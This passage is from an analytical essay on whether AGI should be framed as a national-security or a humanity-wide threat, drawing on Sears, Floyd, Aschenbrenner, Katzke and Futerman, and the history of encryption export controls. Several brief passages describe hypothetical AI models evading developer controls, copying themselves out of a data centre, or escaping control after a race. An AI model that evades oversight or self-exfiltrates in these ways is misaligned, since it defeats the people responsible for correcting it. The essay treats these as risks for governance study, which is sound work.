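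The Biological Weapons Convention turned out better. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up the American programme, saying that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The Soviet Union dropped its objections to a separate treaty in 1971, and the convention opened for signature the following year. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons, so great powers can evidently agree to give up a whole class of weapons while they are rivals.

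This success is less impressive than it looks. Nixon appealed to humanity, but his decision also suited the United States. His advisers thought germ weapons were unreliable and added little to the nuclear arsenal, while a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries. The convention also has no verification system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. On Sears's own test, states adopted a treaty that reduced the danger much less than its text suggests.

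Nixon's decision supports Lewis-Jones's (2025) argument that security for humanity will succeed only if states present it as in their own national interest. He sees the two kinds of security as intertwined because a nuclear winter would destroy the state along with everyone else. This weakens the contrast between the two framings. Perhaps governments need to believe that protecting humanity is good for the nation. If so, speakers who talk only about protecting humanity leave out the reason that officials respond to.

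Sears's third case, AI, begins in 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the danger of uncontrollable AI to a wide audience. According to Sears, states had mostly securitized AI as a technology for national supremacy. In 2017, for example, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

But Sears did not see how the case turned out. He defended his dissertation in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023), a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and seven months before the heads of the leading laboratories publicly warned of extinction from AI. Few influential people had yet asked governments to treat AI as a threat to humanity, so states had little chance to refuse. His account describes the starting conditions well, but it ends too early to provide a third historical outcome.

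Uchaev and Kvartalnov explain the atomic failure differently in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024). They compare nuclear weapons with climate change and find that policy makers in a world divided into states tend to "eternalize" threats to everyone, which in practice means learning to live with them.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears but gives more weight to timing. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they endangered humanity. By the time most people agreed that they did, governments had built armies and alliances around them and could no longer easily remove them. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major war rarer but far worse. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year is easy for any one government to tolerate, but over a century it adds up to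 about 63%. In surveys, many Americans and Russians said nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems, because they thought it was far off or that they could do nothing about it.

The article's summary borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have written a book on the dangers of superintelligence. In this image, AI companies climb a ladder in the dark and get five times as much money at each rung, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Even a company with no competitors might be tempted to climb one more rung, so persuading people to reject the national framing would not remove that temptation.

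### From the bomb to AGI

*Against Aschenbrenner*, the July 2024 essay by the critic who counted the uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness*, relies on Sears. It starts from the claim that the two framings compete, because protecting a nation usually calls for military strength, while protecting humanity from AGI calls for mutual restraint. It then cites Sears's finding that when the national framing has won, states have failed to remove the danger and have often made it worse. By this argument, Aschenbrenner is promoting the framing with the worse record, since he treats AGI as a national matter with China as the enemy.

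One investor's essay might not matter much, so the critic also has to show that experts can change how governments see a threat. Scientists had some success doing this with the ozone hole and nuclear winter. The atomic physicists tried in the 1940s, but officials outmanoeuvred them. Edward Teller, one of the physicists to whom Aschenbrenner compares his peers, helped persuade Washington in the 1980s to accept false claims about Soviet capabilities. By 2024, people from the AI safety community had jobs in the British civil service, the American safety institute and the RAND Corporation. The critic thought this community's response to Aschenbrenner would matter more than Aschenbrenner himself.

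The final premise is that a national framing would close off three ways of making AGI safer:

- **A moratorium.** A government that believes its survival depends on having AGI first will not agree to stop.
- **A joint international project.** States that see AGI as a contest will not trust one another enough to build it together. The critic cites the Baruch Plan as evidence.
- **Slowing down later.** Aschenbrenner wants the United States to spend part of its lead on safety, but security institutions may not recognize that they have a lead. In the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" that was actually in their favour, and the Manhattan Project carried on after it was clear that Germany had no bomb.

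The third item is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner, because his plan depends on it. A president has to build the lead by convincing the country that coming second would be fatal, and then use it by convincing the same people that a six-month delay is fine. When the German threat disappeared in 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

The first two items are less certain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a race on grounds of American national security, so a national framing can support restraint if officials think racing would get their country attacked. The critic nearly accepts this, because fear of a first strike would give each side a selfish reason to agree that neither should build superintelligence. Such a bargain might also be easier than the one Baruch offered in 1946, when one side already had the weapon. In 2024 neither side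 had superintelligence or could be sure of winning.

*Against Aschenbrenner* also argues that a moratorium would sacrifice less than people assume. If AGI turned out to cost ten or a hundred times more than Aschenbrenner expected, only governments could pay for it, and they would do so only after securitizing AGI. Without securitization, states could decline to make an enormous and dangerous purchase. This argument was clever in 2024 but is much weaker now. Private investors kept paying for progress in AI without a government project, so a moratorium would now mean stopping something profitable.

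### Objections from readers

Several people who replied to the essay objected to its logic. The critic had written that macrosecuritization failure is "definitionally" dangerous, and one reader answered that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. The objection is sound, because if failure means that states did not reduce the danger, then saying that failure leaves the danger in place only repeats the definition.

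The critic conceded that the wording was poor and the definition "quite slippery", and could imagine cases in which macrosecuritization fails but states still act effectively. In the critic's revised account, the open question is whether national framing causes states to fail. That is the right question, but it is hard to answer because "reduce or neutralize" covers very different results. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 has probably reduced the number of nuclear states, yet the warheads remain. The critic counts non-proliferation as a partial success, but a stricter reader could count it as a failure under the same definition.

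The choice of cases is a bigger problem, and the critic's answer to it is incomplete. When readers complained of an appeal to authority, the critic replied that Sears's three detailed case studies and several shorter ones justified relying on him. There are ten cases in all, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter, climate change and the loss of biodiversity. Three long studies can show how a national framing might defeat a humanity framing, but they are too few to show how often this happens, especially when one was still unfinished.

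The cases also differ in how much states valued the technology. Governments wanted the atomic bomb because it was enormously powerful, and they wanted germ weapons much less. Manufacturers were developing substitutes for the chemicals that caused the ozone hole, and American officials calculated that the benefits of a ban would far exceed its costs. States may have cooperated on germ weapons and ozone because they had little to lose. National framing would then be a result of how valuable the technology was, and changing the words would not have saved the Baruch Plan. One reader similarly suggested that military and economic incentives could matter as much as rhetoric, or more, in the case of AGI.

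It is also doubtful that anyone securitized the ozone hole. Governments dealt with it through a treaty, a timetable and later amendments, which looks more like riskification. If so, one of the best examples of states protecting humanity is evidence that ordinary diplomacy can work, and offers little support for emergency framing.

Other readers thought AI too unusual for such comparisons. The critic answered that historical analogies are useful but limited, and that Aschenbrenner relies on them as well. This is a fair reply to Aschenbrenner, who cannot reasonably use the Manhattan Project as a model and then object when others mention how it ended. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways that make a humanity framing harder to establish than it was in 1946. After August 1945, people knew what an atomic bomb did, while experts still disagree about whether AGI would escape control. Companies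 also sell AI to hundreds of millions of people, whereas uranium has few civilian uses.

A practical objection troubled sympathetic readers most. One saw too much political opposition to any sensible measure and was "increasingly coming over to Leopold's side", because national security officials might at least have some influence with Republicans. This reader asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor a humanity framing was likely.

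The critic was also pessimistic about a second Trump administration, but denied that this made Aschenbrenner's plan the best remaining option and called it "amongst the worst". Governments can do much useful work under ordinary law, such as requiring better computer security, restricting the spread of model weights, setting technical standards and testing models. A national emergency could push this work aside. This is a reasonable answer about what to do in the meantime, but it does not show that ordinary measures would be enough if AGI is as dangerous as the critic believes, or that a humanity framing could win. The critic admits that the essay is not a full defence of either a humanity framing or slowing down.

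Another reader identified what may be the real disagreement, which is whether researchers with a sufficient lead could solve the technical problem of controlling superintelligence within months. Aschenbrenner seems confident that they could. If he is right, a national project with such a lead might protect humanity quite well. The critic's historical cases cannot settle this, because it is a question about engineering.

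### Texts that make AI the threat

Since 2023, people with more standing than the critic have tried to put humanity first. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, published in May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

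In the statement, the signatories name a threat to humanity but no point of no return, and they ask for no particular measure. Someone making a full security claim says the threat must come before everything else, while the signatories asked for it to rank alongside pandemics. In Floyd's terms, the statement was at most a securitizing request, and a mild one. Its brevity was probably deliberate, since people who agree about a danger often disagree about the remedy.

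Hobson and Corry note that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of AI companies to discuss existential risks, and that his office acknowledged such a risk on 25 May, a few days before the statement came out. The signatories therefore reinforced a change that was already under way. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised research and cooperation. Governments, the audience in this case, accepted that the danger might be real and chose to manage it as a risk.

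Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, was more combative. When the US-China commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, he replied that an AGI race is a "suicide race", because nobody knows how to control a system that can improve itself. In his account, the race threatens both China and the United States, since whichever country wins will also die.

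In his reply, Tegmark was mainly trying to defeat the commission's securitizing move. He called the proposed project a threat to American national security, using the commission's own referent object against it, much as Lewis-Jones would advise. In an essay the month before, he had proposed that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own companies, as they do on drug makers, which would be ordinary law. There is no evidence that Tegmark caused the commission's change of emphasis in 2025, or that the commission accepted his view of the danger.

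By 2026 the argument had shifted to the speed of AI development, as in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI systems were starting to improve AI systems across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the companies' pace of progress, and seeking cooperation between governments. Two years earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had favoured a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain a clear advantage over its rivals. One person can evidently hold both framings, or move from one to the other as the technology changes.

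Amodei, unlike Tegmark, can slow down his own company, and the delay he announced before Anthropic's next training run was a real measure. But a company breaks no rule by postponing its own work, and using outside evaluators is a precaution. The only part of his proposal that might require an exception to normal law is coordination between competitors, because firms that agree to slow down could violate competition law. His essay is best read as a proposal for riskification, although he considers the risk urgent.

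Responses to the essay followed the same pattern. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The reported terms of the White House Accord, which came 17 days after the essay, did not address pace. Among those who presented AI itself as the threat, only Sanders called it an emergency.

Humanity framing has obtained meetings, declarations, test programmes and voluntary audits. On Sears's definition this is probably macrosecuritization failure, at least so far and assuming that the danger is real. His explanation, a contest between two ideas of security, fits less clearly, because the national framing did not win an AGI project either. Under Trump both framings mostly lost to the wish to let companies build and sell. Wæver points out that securitization also competes with the particular way of thinking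 in each area of life, which in economics means the market. In the argument over AI, market thinking has so far been stronger than either idea of security.

### Who would speak for humanity?

Even if the humanity framing could win, Hobson and Corry would hesitate to welcome it. Their 2023 response to Sears credits him with thinking carefully about security in a field that had mostly assumed it was good. But they argue that calling humanity the referent object is a securitizing move, not just a description of fact. Whoever makes that move also decides who belongs to humanity, what counts as its survival and which measures are necessary.

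Hobson and Corry give historical reasons for concern about appeals to protect humanity. Europeans long excluded some peoples from the category of the human by calling them savages, and empires committed great violence in the name of civilization. More recently, liberal states have justified wars as protecting human life. Speaking of "humanity" can also obscure that some people cause a danger and others suffer most from it. Hobson and Corry fear that "a global security elite" would end up governing everyone else through the existing international hierarchy.

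They also doubt that the grammar of security can be applied on a larger scale without keeping its ties to the state. Wæver modelled it on what governments said and did in the Cold War. If a claim about national survival justifies a strong national executive, a claim about planetary survival may justify a planetary one. Their most alarming example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considers global surveillance and preventive policing as measures that might be necessary if a few individuals could destroy civilization. Lewis-Jones likewise suggests that a world government with a monopoly of nuclear force may be morally required.

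The Baruch Plan shows how a government can hear an appeal to humanity as a rival's bid for power, a suspicion that is sometimes justified. Baruch spoke for mankind, but the authority he proposed would have inspected Soviet territory and punished violations without a veto, while the United States kept its bombs until the final stage. Soviet diplomats objected that countries friendly to Washington would hold the majority, though the Soviet Union also had its own reasons for refusing, including a well-advanced bomb project.

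An AGI moratorium could raise the same suspicion. If governments banned training runs above today's largest size, the companies and countries already at the frontier would keep the best models, and everyone else would have to stop before catching up. Several of the most prominent people who have warned of extinction run those companies. In another paper, Sears defined a great power as a state able to threaten humanity's existence, and found only three: China, Russia and the United States. His theory makes agreement among the great powers decisive, so most of humanity would have little say in its own protection.

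A humanity framing is still preferable to a national one despite this objection. Aschenbrenner's plan would also give a small elite enormous power, openly for the benefit of one side. An African or Indian government has reason to distrust both arrangements, but under a humanity framing it can at least complain that the rulers are breaking their stated principle. Hobson and Corry leave open whether existential security would bring necessary collective measures or erode normal politics.

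Their criticism does show that a universal purpose doesn't make a measure safe. How much power a measure concentrates depends on what enforcing it would take. The critic imagines a moratorium in which states watch each other closely and hold force in reserve. While only a few dozen data centres can train the most advanced models, inspectors could enforce it without watching ordinary people. If training becomes cheap enough for a university or a criminal gang, they would have to look in many more places, and the arrangement would begin to resemble Bostrom's. *Against Aschenbrenner* predicts that humanity securitization would crowd out ordinary politics much less than national securitization would, but leaves the question for later work. The prediction is plausible for a pause of a year or two, but much less so for a ban that has to last for decades.

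## When a security framing is justified and how it is undone

The same emergency speech could lead to a one-year pause or a ban lasting decades. It would help to know beforehand when such a speech is justified and how the emergency could end. Most securitization scholars say little about when it is justified because they share Wæver's preference for ordinary politics. In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd replies that the COVID-19 pandemic unsettled this preference. Floyd argues that more than five million people had died and lockdowns had worked, so anyone who still thought the emergency measures were wrong had to explain why doing without them would have been better.

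### What a company cannot do

A leading AI model is expensive to train, but anyone who copies its weights gets it almost for free. A company can guard against ordinary criminals by buying better security. A foreign intelligence service, however, can bribe or threaten staff, get an agent hired as an engineer, tamper with equipment before it arrives, and keep trying for years. The company has no spies of its own to warn it and cannot legally strike back. It also bears only part of the loss if a theft endangers the whole country, so it will probably spend too little on preventing one. Even opponents of an AGI race accept much of this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says that capable states may manage to steal critical data despite strict security.

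A company also cannot make anyone else stop. Anthropic could delay its own training run in 2026, but it had no power over OpenAI's or Google's, and an agreement among the three might have broken competition law. If a run is dangerous and its owner refuses to end it, someone has to be able to shut down the computers, by force if necessary, and under the rule of law only the state can do that. By December 2026, Congress had not given any agency that power over AI, so in a crisis a president would have to look for it in emergency statutes.

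Security language may also reach people whom safety language does not. Even Leicht, who opposes securitization, thinks a security framing might win Republicans over to safety rules. Events in June 2026 support his view. Ten days after Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing, administration officials called two of Anthropic's models a national security matter and had them offline within hours. No appeal to AI safety had achieved anything similar in Washington.

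Defenders of a security framing can also argue that critics compare it with the wrong alternative. Critics contrast emergency rule with open democratic debate, but a handful of executives already decide much of what happens inside AI companies, and they do so in private. Legislators on a secret committee are at least elected, while these executives are not.

These concerns make a strong case for involving the state, but they support different policies. The danger of theft is a reason for intelligence agencies to warn companies, test their defences and help vet their staff, none of which requires the government to build AGI. The danger of a training run going wrong is a reason to give the state the power to stop work. Only the fear that a rival will soon hold a decisive weapon supports a crash project to build AGI.

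### Floyd's conditions

Floyd models her theory on the just war tradition, which for centuries has tried to limit when armies may fight and what they may do. Her aim is likewise to make securitization rarer and less destructive. A government may begin one only if it meets five conditions:

1. **Just reason.** The danger is objectively real and sufficiently probable. It threatens to destroy people, another species, an ecosystem, or a society or its political system, or to strip one of these of its essential character.
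2. **Just referent.** The referent object deserves defending because it meets basic human needs. A political order has to meet a minimum of its own people's needs and respect those of outsiders. Human beings qualify automatically.
3. **Right intention.** The securitizing actor sincerely means to protect the referent object it has named.
4. **Proportionality.** The expected good is greater than the expected harm, and only the good named in the just cause counts.
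5. **Chance of success.** Securitization has a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than less harmful alternatives.

Three more conditions govern conduct. The measures must be appropriate and aim only at the threat. They must be necessary, which means effective, as harmless overall as possible, and less harmful to the referent object than giving up would be. Those who carry them out must respect a limited number of relevant human rights. Floyd quotes the criminologist Lucia Zedner, who compares security to a fire engine that may run people down on its way to the fire.

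The last three conditions concern how securitization should end. A government must desecuritize once it has neutralized the threat, or immediately if the securitization was unjust. It should ideally announce this publicly and drop the security language and measures at once. It should also repair enough of the damage to prevent a relapse.

A government that meets the conditions for securitizing is permitted, but not required, to do so. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, Floyd argues that it has a duty to securitize only after it has tried less harmful options at least once and they have failed. Until then, she thinks, it should keep some freedom to choose its response. She makes an exception when the evidence is already plain, such as when missiles are in the air and there is no time for diplomacy.

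As in 2016, Floyd does not require an audience's consent, and she does not require a legitimate authority either. The criminologist Ian Loader, writing in the same symposium, finds the omission of the audience surprising. The omission matters a good deal for AI because secrecy alone does not disqualify a project on Floyd's account, although much of the case against a secret AGI project is that outsiders could not judge it.

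### A crash project and an order to stop

Suppose the president considers two proposals. The first is for the government to secretly merge the leading laboratories and build AGI before China does. The second is to use emergency powers to halt a single training run for sixty days, because tests suggest the model is evading its developers' controls.

| Condition | Secret crash project | Order to halt one run |
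|---|---|---|
| Just reason | Unproven unless China is close and a lead would be decisive | Depends on the test results for this model |
| Just referent | Doubtful if the plan leaves other peoples defenceless | Met, since the order protects people in general |
| Right intention | Fails if the real aim is dominance or contracts | Fails if the real aim is to punish the company |
| Proportionality | Fails unless the builders can control the result | Probably met for a short halt |
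| Chance of success | Fails if a verified agreement would work better | Good if nobody else is close to the same model |
| Appropriate measures | Hard to meet, since secrecy spreads to related research | Met if the order covers only this run |
| Necessity | Fails if better security for companies would do | Fails if the company would stop when asked |
| Discrimination | At risk from vetting, monitoring and limits on leaving | Easy to meet |

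The order is better justified than the crash project, mainly because officials can check the facts behind it. The model exists, its developers have records of what it did, and outside testers can repeat the experiments within days, though they may disagree about what the results mean. To justify the crash project, officials would have to know what a rival intends, how soon it could succeed, and whether a system that nobody has built would defeat every existing defence.

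Whether a security framing is justified can also depend on the referent object. In a hypothetical example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system instead. A government that cares only about national survival, and regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, will build because a 10% risk is lower than a 20% risk. But if China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, holding back carries only a 2% risk of extinction, compared with 10% for building. The project could therefore be proportionate if the referent object is the United States but reckless if it is humanity.

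Floyd's rule about which goods count makes the project harder to justify. Its sponsors could not count cures for disease or faster growth as benefits, because they would have justified the project as a defence against China. Under Floyd's conditions, China's government could also claim a just reason for sabotaging an American project if it really would leave Chinese people at another state's mercy.

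The order to halt a run can also be abused. The directive against Fable 5 in June 2026 had a similar effect, and whether it met Floyd's first condition depends on what officials knew but did not write down. If Anthropic was right that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them, there was no just reason for the directive. Its necessity is doubtful in any case, because it was aimed at foreign nationals but cut off everyone. Even a justified order may achieve little if several laboratories are close to the same capability and the president can stop only one. Extending the halt to every large run would bring the problems of a long moratorium.

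### Two races against nobody

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes two American crash programmes whose supporters believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy, when in both cases the enemy had decided not to race.

Many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project joined because they feared a German bomb. Germany considered a full-scale programme but decided against it in June 1942. Its experts expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, also could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. The American effort later took 0.4% of GDP in its peak year.

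The second programme began after the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. By the following summer, American intelligence was predicting that the Soviets would have several hundred such missiles by 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, was so sure that nuclear war was coming that he did not join RAND's generous pension plan. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles on one site, when the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages".

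The missile gap fails Floyd's first condition fairly clearly. Soviet bombs were a real danger to American cities, but the threat used to justify the build-up, a missile force able to destroy American bombers in a surprise attack, did not exist. The German bomb is harder to judge. German chemists had discovered fission, and in 1941 nobody in Washington could have known what German officials would decide about a bomb the next year. Floyd requires an objective threat, but she accepts that people have to weigh their options on the available evidence. On that evidence, starting the project was reasonable, but continuing it on the same grounds stopped being reasonable after November 1944, when American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

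Belfield estimates that these mistakes brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years. Both figures are guesses, and he concedes that intelligence can also underestimate a rival. American experts expected the Soviets to need about ten years to build a bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. A president who had insisted on proof of a Soviet programme before acting would have been unprepared.

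In a master's thesis, Rataj objects more generally that Floyd's test depends on telling real threats from false ones, when governments are usually very uncertain about a rival's capabilities and intentions. Rataj would therefore return to studying how speakers and audiences construct a threat. The uncertainty is real, as Khrushchev's boast about producing missiles like sausages shows, but a president still has to decide whether to spend the money. The better response is to find out more. Belfield first advises people worried about AGI to check that they are actually in a race, since spying on a rival costs far less than racing one. He also warns them about secrecy. The corrected missile estimate was classified above Top Secret, so most people who had believed in the gap could not learn that it had closed.

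Belfield worried that AI researchers might support a crash programme if they thought a rival had even a 10% chance of reaching AGI first. By December 2026, there was no public evidence of a Chinese crash programme. A secret one is possible, but advocates of an American project still have to show evidence of a rival project or explain why the United States should act without that evidence.

Mistaken fear of a threat can also create that threat. The Soviet Union built its secret biological weapons programme partly because it wrongly believed that the United States would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention.

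### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the race is real, joining it would defeat its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept race advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mostly concerned with survival. They then argue that these assumptions lead to three dangers.

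The first is war. Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, they think China would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, since superintelligence might cancel China's nuclear deterrent. The United States could avoid this only if China did not grasp what was happening, could not see it, or thought it might win. But if China had not grasped it, China would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat it. Hiding data centres on this scale is unlikely to work. And if China thought it might win, it would have to be close behind, which would leave the United States no spare time for safety. Spying makes matters worse, because China can keep pace if it steals the weights and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

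The second danger is loss of control. An advantage becomes decisive only if capabilities jump faster than rivals can react, which is also when engineers have the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. A machine able to overpower the Chinese army could overpower the American one too. The third danger arises if the system can be controlled, because whoever commands it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the voters as over China, and would have built it quickly, in secret and without public input.

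Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, both sides score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, reverses those last two scores, which contradicts their text.) If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back scores an average of 10*p* and racing scores an average of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11%.

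That low threshold depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If a government instead values racing alone at *W*, it should hold back only when *p* is greater than 1/(11 − *W*). At *W* = 9 the threshold is one half, and at 10 or more no amount of trust is enough, because the situation is then a prisoner's dilemma. The main disagreement is therefore about how good winning would be. Someone who expects the winner to keep control of both the machine and the government will set *W* high, as Aschenbrenner in effect does.

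Aschenbrenner's side could also argue that fear of a decisive weapon has not always led to an attack. The United States considered striking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but held back, although a first Chinese bomb could not have disarmed America, whereas superintelligence supposedly could. Aschenbrenner would also repeat that a treaty is unstable when a few months of cheating could decide the outcome.

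Katzke and Futerman answer that inspectors could verify an agreement, because a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This is probably the weakest part of their argument. By 2026 companies were training the most capable models in the same kind of data centres that served their customers, so inspectors would have to find out what the computers were doing as well as where they were.

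A more cautious hawk might give up the idea of a sudden, decisive lead and argue only for staying ahead. Katzke and Futerman do not object to that, since a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But giving up the decisive lead also removes the best reason for a crash project. The project therefore fails Floyd's fifth condition if a verified agreement is achievable. If one is not, the project might pass even with a poor chance of success, because Floyd compares securitization's chances with those of the alternatives rather than setting an absolute standard. The project would still have to be proportionate.

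### Four ways out

In *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), Lene Hansen identifies four ways the research describes issues moving out of security. These are ideal types, and a real case may combine several.

**Change through stabilization** is the slow process that Wæver saw in détente. Enemies accept each other as legitimate and talk less about threats, but the conflict remains and may flare up again. The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could be a small start to this process. Its drawback is that stabilization protects whoever already holds power. A stable understanding between Washington and Beijing might suit both governments and their largest companies better than it suits anyone else.

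In **replacement**, one issue leaves the security agenda as another takes its place. The US-China commission's top technology goal changed from an AGI race in 2024 to "Quantum First" in 2025. This looks like replacement, although the commission never withdrew its earlier advice. Some theorists think replacement is inevitable because political communities need an enemy. If they are right, AI might lose its emergency status without the country becoming less anxious.

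**Rearticulation** means offering a political solution to the dangers and grievances behind the security claim. In its fuller versions, the parties stop seeing each other as enemies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could end this way if Congress specified by law which uses of AI in surveillance and weapons are allowed. A company's refusal to sell would then be a legal and contractual matter, and officials would have less excuse to treat it as sabotage.

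In **silencing**, an issue drops out of view without being resolved. When NIST told scientists to remove "AI safety" from their expected skills, the term became less visible, but the dangers it referred to did not change. People who worry about those dangers lose the words to debate them publicly, as well as to call them an emergency. Because silencing may also reduce alarming language, a fall in such language does not show that an issue has returned to ordinary politics.

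### How encryption left the munitions list

During the Cold War the American government put strong encryption on the Munitions List alongside missiles and tanks, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. These controls made some sense while the main users were armies and embassies. By the early 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted encryption too.

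Several groups pressed for change. Software companies complained that they could not sell products that their foreign competitors were selling. Civil liberties groups said that the controls threatened privacy. Phil Zimmermann, a cryptographer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991. It spread abroad, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The NSA and the FBI resisted, fearing that they would lose the ability to read messages. A majority of the House eventually co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

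The government gave way in stages. In 1992 it let companies export products with 40-bit keys, which were weak enough for the NSA to break. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a strong encryption device whose keys officials could obtain, but hardly anyone wanted it. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days, and the compromise became hard to defend. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail products of any strength after a technical review. It also allowed programmers to post public source code after notifying the government.

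Military encryption stayed on the Munitions List, exports to embargoed countries were still banned, and companies still had to submit products for review and file reports. The agencies also found other ways to read messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had been secretly working to weaken commercial encryption. The old rules also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s, which attackers could exploit.

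In Hansen's terms this was mostly rearticulation, since officials stopped treating exporters as arms dealers and began treating them as regulated businesses. Encryption is also a counterexample to Leicht's claim that securitization is irreversible. He argues that the secrets, the companies' protected positions and the Pentagon's new budget lines become hard to undo, but encryption did return to ordinary politics, though only after a decade of lawsuits and lobbying.

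AGI would probably be harder to bring back, for several reasons:

- **Money.** Encryption controls cost companies sales, so they fought them. An AGI project would pay its contractors and shut out their competitors, giving the most powerful companies a reason to defend it.
- **Availability.** The mathematics of encryption was public, and foreign firms sold equivalent products, so the controls mostly handicapped Americans. Training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so controls could work for longer.
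- **Harm.** Strong encryption mainly protects its users. Criminals benefit too, but a program that scrambles messages cannot attack a power grid or escape from its developers.
- **Reversibility.** If relaxing the encryption rules had been a mistake, the police would have lost some wiretaps. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model could do much more harm, and nobody could call them back.

The last two reasons also mean some controls on AGI might be worth keeping. The encryption case is a better model for ending unnecessary secrecy than for deciding which AI systems are safe to release.

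### Keeping AI under civilian law

Leicht would rather prevent securitization than reverse it. He suggests a coalition of free-market advocates in the technology industry, isolationists who oppose arms races, and people concerned with AI safety, including some leading laboratories. If the coalition succeeded, companies would stay in charge of development for longer, legislators would handle the risks through civilian technology policy, and the debate would stay in the open. He accepts that this would also mean more chaos and uncertainty.

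The coalition could plausibly block a crash project, because each group has its own reasons to dislike one, but it would find governing harder. The encryption coalition agreed on a simple demand, to let Americans sell and publish strong encryption. Leicht's allies disagree about the main question, since safety advocates want binding limits on AI companies and many free-market advocates want hardly any. If they kept the Pentagon out and then deadlocked over regulation, the government would have no civilian powers ready when the next serious accident happened, and emergency powers would seem better than having none.

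Floyd's fifth condition, that emergency powers are justified only if less harmful measures would work less well, suggests a way round this. A legislature can make emergency powers unnecessary by creating good ordinary powers in advance. For example, a civilian agency could have a statutory right to stop a training run for a fixed period, with written reasons and quick review by a court. Ordinary regulators can already act quickly. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. But many other countries had already grounded it, so a civilian regulator can also be too slow or too close to the industry.

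Preparation would also help with Loader's worry that nobody has time for ethics in a crisis. Floyd replies that about a fortnight passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with symptoms to stay at home and Britain's legal lockdown. A model copying itself out of a data centre might leave only hours, so legislators would have to settle beforehand what evidence justifies a halt, who may order it and when it ends.

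If a crash project had already begun, Congress could set a date on which its special powers expire. The record of such sunset clauses is mixed. In 2001 Congress gave sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an end date, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. One of the other two, which the NSA had used to collect Americans' phone records, lapsed in 2020. Annual renewal is an even weaker limit, since presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A better clause would tie the project's powers to their justification by ending them unless Congress voted to extend them after reading a new estimate of the rival's progress, written by an agency that does not run the project. This would have forced a vote on the Manhattan Project when the German threat disappeared in 1944.

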